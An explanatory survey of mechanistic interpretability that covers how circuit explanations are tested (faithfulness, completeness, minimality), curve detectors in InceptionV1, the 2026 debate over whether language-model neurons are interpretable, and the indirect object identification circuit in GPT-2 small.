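# How far manual circuit analysis can explain the algorithms neural networks learn

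## What a circuit explanation claims and how it is checked

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm it runs. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, of which there may be a handful or many billions, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every parameter and repeat every calculation exactly, but may still not know why it gives the answers it does. Circuit analysis is the branch of the field that looks for an algorithm in those parameters. An analyst picks one thing the network does, looks for the parts responsible, and tries to explain in understandable terms what each part contributes.

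Researchers have produced some very detailed circuit explanations, mostly by hand, but several that seemed convincing later turned out to be wrong. How much to trust an explanation depends on what it claims and which tests it has passed.

### The parts of a network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 5 when it receives 3 and 1. When it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, so it outputs 0. Training adjusts the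 weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as a set of parts that pass information through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which begins as the embedding. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream entering any layer is the sum of the embedding and the results of all earlier layers.

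A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer is a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. A transformer with no heads could only guess the next token from the current one, as in "Obama" after "Barack". After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely. The loss of a language model is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

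Circuit analysts represent the network as a graph. A node is a part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, and an edge is a connection between two parts. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges said to carry out a given behaviour. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network. *MechRL* (2026) treats GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Even this coarse division has roughly 32,000 edges, because every part writes to a stream that all later parts read.

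### Neurons and features

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they can be polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually.

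The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by proposing that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. When features overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but this causes little interference if features are rarely present together. For example, two features can share a single number, which goes up for one and down for the other. A ReLU applied to that number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative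 recovers the second. Recovery fails only when both are present and cancel. Small networks trained to test the idea do store features this way, though how much large models do so is still disputed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that even features at exact right angles produce polysemantic neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) suggests another possible cause, which is that noise during training may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

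### The manual routine

A review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure that most circuit studies follow. The analyst first chooses a behaviour, a set of inputs that bring it out, and a number that measures it. For example, the behaviour might be completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the number might be the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a wrong answer such as "Rome". The analyst also decides what counts as a node, most often an attention head or an MLP layer.

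The analyst next finds the parts that matter by intervening on the network. In activation patching, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, such as the France sentence and the same sentence about Italy, and copies one part's activation from the Italy run into the France run. If the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that part carried information about the country. Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Both answers here are cities, so it will not reveal the parts that make the model answer with a city.

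Ablation is a cruder method that replaces a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then checks what the network can no longer do. The replacement can be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary, because later parts may rely on a part's average output as a constant, and zero removes that too. Using an average keeps whatever the averaged inputs have in common and removes what varies among them, so the choice of those inputs matters.

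The analyst next examines the weights and activations of each candidate part. The weights show which earlier parts feed a neuron most strongly, or what a head would copy from a token it attended to. The activations show which inputs activate the part. From this evidence, the analyst guesses what each part does, and the guesses together make up an algorithm, a short procedure with every step assigned to some part of the network. The analyst then tries to disprove it. Olah and colleagues hold that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to the weights. Sharkey and colleagues list other tests, among them predicting unusual inputs on which the network will fail, building a replacement part by hand and checking that the network still works, and trying the whole method on a network whose algorithm is already known.

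In practice, researchers repeat the guessing and testing several times, and published papers rarely show more than the last round. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. They also note that a circuit can match the network well on average over a set of inputs but poorly on a particular input.

### Three criteria

The final check usually tests the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for it, and studies from late 2026 still use them. In these criteria, *F* is the average score on the chosen measure, *M* is the full network and *C* is the circuit. Running the circuit means running the network with every part outside *C* ablated.

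**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit matches the full network. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, which should be small. Many later studies report a ratio instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) it is

(*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with everything ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 1, or 100%. The ratio can go above 1, because some of the omitted parts may have been working against the answer. A circuit at 120% is no closer to the network than one at 80%.

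A circuit is **complete** if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including backups. To test this, researchers remove the same set of parts *K* from the circuit *C* and the full network *M*, then compare how much of the behaviour remains in each, as measured by *F*. The difference |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every possible *K* inside the circuit. Checking every *K* is impractical for all but small circuits, since 26 parts already have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled some subsets and searched for ones that give a large difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests only the case where *K* is the whole circuit, measuring how much of the behaviour remains after it is removed, with 0 as the ideal.

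**Minimality** means that every part of the circuit is needed. A part passes if removing it makes a real difference once some set of other parts has also been removed. If parts were only removed one at a time, redundant circuits would fail the test, because the remaining parts could make up for the missing one.

One popular kind of evidence does not test any of this. Every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so an analyst can often split the final answer into contributions from each part that sum exactly to the total. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives such a breakdown and describes it as an accounting identity with no bearing on faithfulness. To test faithfulness, it keeps 67 named heads and the late MLP layers and replaces the output of every other head, but only at the query position. Everything at earlier positions runs normally, so passing this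 test verifies only the last stage of the computation, and the earlier stages need other evidence.

### A network with a backup

A network with two parts is enough to show how an explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose the network outputs max(*a*, *b*), the larger of its two activations. Both activations are 1 on "yes" inputs and 0 on "no" inputs, and the two kinds of input are equally common. The measure is the difference in output between "yes" and "no" inputs.

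| What runs | Output on "yes" | Output on "no" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* kept, *b* set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* kept, *b* fixed at its average, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *a* set to zero, *b* kept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the proposed circuit is {*a*}, setting *b* to zero preserves the whole gap, and the circuit scores 100% on faithfulness. Fixing *b* at its mean of 0.5 keeps the output from falling below 0.5 on "no" inputs, which halves the gap and lowers the score to 50%. Giving *b* its value from a randomly chosen other input also yields 50% on average. For the same function, an analyst who used only zeros would conclude that *a* is sufficient on its own, while one who used only averages would attribute half of the gap to *a* and, by symmetry, half to *b*. They would disagree because zero ablation measures how the network performs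 without *b*, and mean ablation measures how it performs with *b* fixed at an intermediate value. Scores for real circuits can vary much more than this with the choice of replacement.

The circuit {*a*} is also incomplete. Deleting *a* from the full network leaves the gap at 1 because *b* is a backup, but deleting *a* from the circuit leaves it empty, with a gap of 0. This is the largest possible difference in this example. Adding *b* makes the circuit complete. The circuit {*a*, *b*} is also minimal, because once either part is gone, removing the other takes the gap from 1 to 0. If the analyst had tested the parts one at a time in the intact network, both would have looked useless.

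### Enough, in use, and the right algorithm

A circuit explanation can make three claims that are easy to confuse: that certain parts of the network are enough to produce the behaviour, that the network actually uses those parts, and that those parts run a particular algorithm.

A faithfulness score is evidence about whether a circuit is sufficient, and only for the inputs, measure and replacement values used to compute it. In the toy network, {*a*} is sufficient when *b* is zero. Patching leads to the same conclusion, because copying *a* from a "yes" run into a "no" run changes the output from 0 to 1.

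Whether the network uses a part is harder to establish. If the analyst copies *a* in the other direction, from a "no" run into a "yes" run, the output stays at 1, which might suggest that the network does not use *a*. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part when the analyst examines parts one at a time in the intact network. They propose removing the main part first and seeing which other parts become more important. In the toy case, deleting *b* has no effect while *a* is present but removes the entire gap once *a* is gone. Deleting a part with no connection to the output would have no effect in either case.

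This happens in real models too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 16 circuits, each found for a single prompt in the style of a children's story. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full model gave to its predicted word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 of them. For some prompts, including those where the next word was "mirror" or "read", a small circuit was enough to produce the prediction, but removing it left the full model's prediction largely intact.

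Showing that a circuit is sufficient and that the network uses it does not establish which algorithm it implements. The circuit {*a*, *b*} is the whole toy network, so it is faithful and complete by definition, whatever the network does with the two numbers. Since *a* and *b* are always equal, an analyst who only watched the network run could describe it as taking the larger, the smaller or the average, and all three descriptions would predict every output correctly. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 distinguishes these descriptions, because the larger is 1, the smaller is 0 and the average is 0.5. This combination never occurs in normal operation, and forcing a network into states it never reaches can produce behaviour that is a poor guide to how it ordinarily works. But an explanation should also hold for new inputs, and *a* and *b* might well differ on some of those.

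### What makes an explanation faithful

"Faithful" also has a broader sense than the score. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer are close to the network's actual activations. They place explanatory faithfulness at the second of the three levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982: what a system computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and what physical machinery it runs on. Two programs that sort the same lists into the same order match at the first level, but can differ at the second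 by using different algorithms.

The definition as stated is a little too weak. The account on which the toy network averages *a* and *b* is wrong, yet it gives the correct output and both correct intermediate values for every "yes" and "no" input. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to match the network's at each stage. The averaging account doesn't meet this requirement, but only an intervention can show that.

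They also accept that no explanation is best for every purpose. A rough account is enough for someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants a guarantee about its safety. What counts as precise also depends on a measure that a person has to choose. However, their definition assumes that each network contains its own explanation for the analyst's account to match. If a network has several equally good explanations, it is not obvious which one the analyst should be faithful to.

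## Reading neurons one at a time, from InceptionV1 to language models

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI made the first large attempt to work out by hand how a trained network computes its outputs. They chose InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. They looked especially closely at a family of ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines. Nobody designed these neurons, and the network was trained only to name the right category.

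### Ten curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the ten neurons as variants of one design. Each responds most strongly to a curve facing a particular way, and its activation falls gradually as the curve turns away from that angle. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the response. Together the ten cover most angles, and some other neurons that respond to two angles help fill the gaps.

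It is fairly easy to show that a neuron responds to curves, but much harder to show that it responds to nothing else. The researchers began with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they tried to make the procedure produce varied images. Olah, who had led the team, explained why this method is useful in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely appear alongside the cause.

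However, feature visualization shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so the group also looked at ordinary photographs, mostly for neuron 379 in its layer. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the layer below by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. These products and the bias add up to the input to neuron 379's ReLU, so the products show which earlier neurons raised it. Those neurons were responding to the curves in the pictures.

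Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. The groups separated well by activation, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the neuron. Multiplying weights by activations often revealed a faint one. After looking at hundreds of curves, he was seeing afterimages and found it hard to tell which of the faint curves were real.

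Weak activations complicate any account of a neuron because they are so common. Neuron 379 fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. *Curve Detectors* estimates how much the weak cases matter by weighting each level of activation by both its size and its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible given the faint curves but is still a judgement.

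Drawings gave a cleaner test because the group could set the angle and radius of each curve. The best drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. But barely perceptible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

### Reading the weights and writing new ones

The researchers examined the weights to find out how the detectors worked. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, here five by five. Each weight gives the effect on the later neuron when the earlier one fires at that position.

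A grid like this is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. Olah and colleagues examined the grids connecting simpler curve detectors in one layer to the ten full detectors in the next. When the two neurons respond to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve itself. At each point along that arc, the later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve running in the right direction, and pieces facing the opposite way count against it. Detectors at other angles use a rotated version of the same pattern, so one explanation of the algorithm covers all ten, although many smaller weights remained unexplained.

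If the account is right, setting weights by hand according to it should produce working curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this from scratch in *Curve Circuits*. Their artificial neurons gave approximately the same activations as the learned ones on drawn curves across a range of angles and radii. Olah told 80,000 Hours that his group could also replace the part of a network they had understood with hand-written weights.

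This is better evidence about the algorithm than ablation could give, because writing out the weights requires knowing how the mechanism works as well as where it is. But the comparison used drawings, and the hand-built version did not handle colours and textures as well as the original. The explanation covers the main mechanism but leaves out some of what makes the original detectors work on photographs.

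The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In 2021, Olah said this was probably the most his group had carefully understood in one circuit. InceptionV1 has roughly seven million, so the circuit is less than 1% of the network. The group expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months.

### Why the approach stalled

At that rate nobody would finish even InceptionV1, although *Curve Detectors* argues that most neurons don't need months. The researchers could usually tell the main function of a family at a glance, and had understood the basics of the curve family that way. But by 2021 the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, millions of times as many as the curve circuit. Olah hoped that recurring patterns, such as the rotated detectors, would reduce the work, and that large models might be easier to read in some ways. He also thought people might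 be willing to pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

Polysemantic neurons were a worse problem, because extra labour doesn't help if a neuron has no single function to find. One circuit in InceptionV1 seemed to show the network creating them. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature appeared to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had a clean car neuron and then mixed it with something unrelated, presumably to save space. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described superposition as the main challenge for the field and much more common in transformers than in vision models. He warned that until researchers understood how features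 overlapped, a model could always behave in ways they had not anticipated.

Early measurements on language models were discouraging too. Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

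Much of the field switched from reading neurons directly to studying features learned by a second network, often a sparse autoencoder. Researchers trained this network to re-express a layer's activations using more features than the layer had neurons, with only a few features active at a time.

### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He calls his essay an informal working hypothesis. The evidence he disputes includes the car circuit he had helped to find. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons should recover it by reading that combination of neurons, but Cammarata reports that none does. The group never published another example, and he knows of no one else who has.

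He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but adopted architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained further versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If lack of space caused superposition, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things together instead.

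For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles separately is reasonable if the two signs have different effects, but a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each pole, can then count as two poles with one main job each.

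The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up new uses next to its old ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well call it polysemantic. Its history explains why it has these uses, and under superposition there would be no such history to find. But an analyst who wants to know what the neuron contributes to a given sentence still has to work out which use is involved, and the context may not make that clear.

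### Ignoring the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tests how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small banks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2, a rise of that size would lower the probability given to the correct token by about 6% on average.

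Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3% of its range. This makes neurons more tractable, because their strong activations are the easiest to describe. *Curve Detectors* had left a similar question open about how to interpret the 45% of neuron 379's output that didn't come from recognizable curves. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weak activations throughout the experts and measure how much performance fell.

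For each of a neuron's strong activations, they also traced which earlier neurons produced it and which later neurons it affected. They then clustered the activations by these causes and effects into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, but they had only a few modes.

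Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are a workable unit. Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

### Objections about size, sorting and data

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. They repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring the share of neurons they had to keep in each to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold. The same pattern held in all four families of dense models (models without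 separate experts).

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Gemma 3 covers a much wider range of sizes than Granite, which explains part of the difference between the families. The counts also depend on the rule of keeping the strongest neurons. A strong activation may have little effect on the output, so a different rule might select fewer neurons. The counts don't contradict the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because that claim is about what neurons do, not how many are in use, but they do make it less useful. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect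 one-line description, a nearly complete account of how the model predicts a single token could involve 286,000 of them.

inneratom-ai also question the 7.8% figure itself. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the figure down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

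Another objection is that the router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. An expert neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but each neuron is tested only on tokens that the router has already assigned to its expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two models of this type, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not carry over.

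The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's conclusions rest on and proposes harder ones, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The post offers no experiment, but the request is fair. One of the main reasons to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unusual situations, and its average loss over ordinary text is little help in predicting that.

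Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks including such cases mostly adds related meanings and doesn't make a neuron unintelligible. When he looked more closely at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures. Independent raters applying a fixed definition of "one job" would be a better test, and inneratom-ai say they are working on a labelling study of the 90% claim.

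### Agents that describe neurons

No one could have audited these models at the pace of the curve work. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of each of the about 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They produced the descriptions cheaply, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

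Tigges and colleagues leave more of the investigation to AI agents, which run experiments on a neuron before describing it. The researchers then test what a judge model can do with only the description. In one test, the judge distinguishes passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text makes this fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would do well even for a neuron that responded only to Denver, because random passages seldom mention either.

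In a more demanding test, the judge simulates the neuron by predicting its activation token by token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the researchers measured how much of that loss the simulated activations could recover. Where the neuron fired strongly, they recovered 73% of what the researchers considered the maximum possible. This tests whether a description captures the information that the rest of the model uses from the neuron, which a list of matching passages can't do. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, much as feature visualization had done with images.

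Agents have therefore taken over much of what Cammarata did by hand with 800 images, but their results still need checking. Cammarata describes an automated tool that attributed several unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron. The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often responding because the next word was "boat". Repeated across hundreds of thousands of neurons, such errors could considerably raise or lower an overall percentage.

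### From descriptions to an algorithm

Describing every neuron still doesn't explain what the neurons do together. Olah compares a neuron to a variable in a computer program, and the weights to the program's instructions. A complete set of neuron descriptions would be a list of variables with helpful names but no code. For instance, someone could correctly describe both parts of the max(*a*, *b*) network without knowing that it outputs the larger input.

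Language models have far more connections between neurons than neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the residual stream links about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and attention heads add further routes. Most of these connections presumably don't matter for any given behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* picks out the ones that do using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in one neuron would alter the output. This automates the search for a circuit, but someone still has to work out what the circuit computes.

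Researchers could see at a glance what the curve detectors responded to, but spent months on detailed tests and on working out how the network built the detectors. The comparable test for an agent would be to take a group of neurons in a language model, write new weights for them using only the agent's own explanation, and put those weights into the model to see whether it still works.

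## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Neurons in language models seemed too hard to interpret, so some researchers worked with larger parts. In 2022, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a circuit made up entirely of attention heads. It is their account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the IOI circuit the most studied circuit in any language model. Researchers have retested it since, with mixed results.

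### The proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and it was positive 99.3% of the time. The model does less well when "Mary" must be more likely than every other word, not just "John". It gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably by this stricter standard.

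The proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues attribute these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal its position |
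| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to the name but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Researchers already knew of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. When a token recurs, these heads attend to the token that followed it before and make it more likely. In this circuit they attend to "went", which followed the first "John", but their output is used as a signal that "John" has appeared before. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence. Without it, the name movers would attend much more to "John".

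The negative name movers make the model less likely to predict the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, since the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Tracing information backwards

Ordinary activation patching can't easily show whether a head writes to the answer directly or influences another head that does, because changing a head's output affects every later part that reads it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these roles by changing only what one head sends to one chosen receiver.

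To test whether a certain head influences what a name mover attends to, the analyst runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The analyst then runs the original sentence again, replacing the chosen head's output with its output from the three-name version and holding every other head at its original output. The MLP layers recompute as usual. The analyst records the input the name mover receives, then gives it that input in a final run on the original sentence and lets everything after it compute normally. If the logit difference falls, the path from the chosen head to the name mover carried useful information.

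Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). On average, these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed a range of name tokens through each head's copying weights. The original name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

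Paths into the name movers led to the four S-inhibition heads, which send two signals. One indicates which name to avoid and the other which position. The researchers separated them by copying in activations from sentences where one or both signals were reversed, or where the name was unrelated. If each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0, the results approximately follow

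logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The formula fits all six combinations with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. It shows what the four heads send and how much each signal affects the logit difference, which is much more informative than knowing only that the heads matter.

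Other parts of the circuit are less well explained. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLP layers intact in all their main experiments. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour, so the circuit depends on layers whose contribution nobody had explained.

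### The backup heads

Most classes contain several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any by ablating all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching after the ablation showed that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to increase it.

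The researchers kept the eight heads with the largest direct effect and called them backup name movers. Only four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one to the second. The researchers grouped all eight together because they become important in the same circumstances. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced these backups. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, which forces the network to cope without them.

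### The original scores

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences. The resulting logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. Every head in the circuit also passed the minimality test, although the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit's weak point was completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the two scored similarly, both for ten random sets of heads and for one class at a time. They then searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, choosing each to widen the gap, and found sets that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers had no explanation for them.

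Wang et al. also built a naive circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers or the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would have been the better one. Removing random sets of heads and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the targeted search found similarly large failures in both.

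### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it as a set of nodes, so a head in the circuit could still send information along connections that the circuit left out. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with edges, which raised the score substantially. The version that matches the published circuit most closely also keeps each head only at the positions Wang and colleagues specified. Its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

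Other changes also affected the score. It fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, and again when they ablated heads at every position. It rose when they averaged over more sentences. Sentences that began with the repeated name ("When John and Mary...") scored higher than those that began with the other name. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages gives a much higher score.

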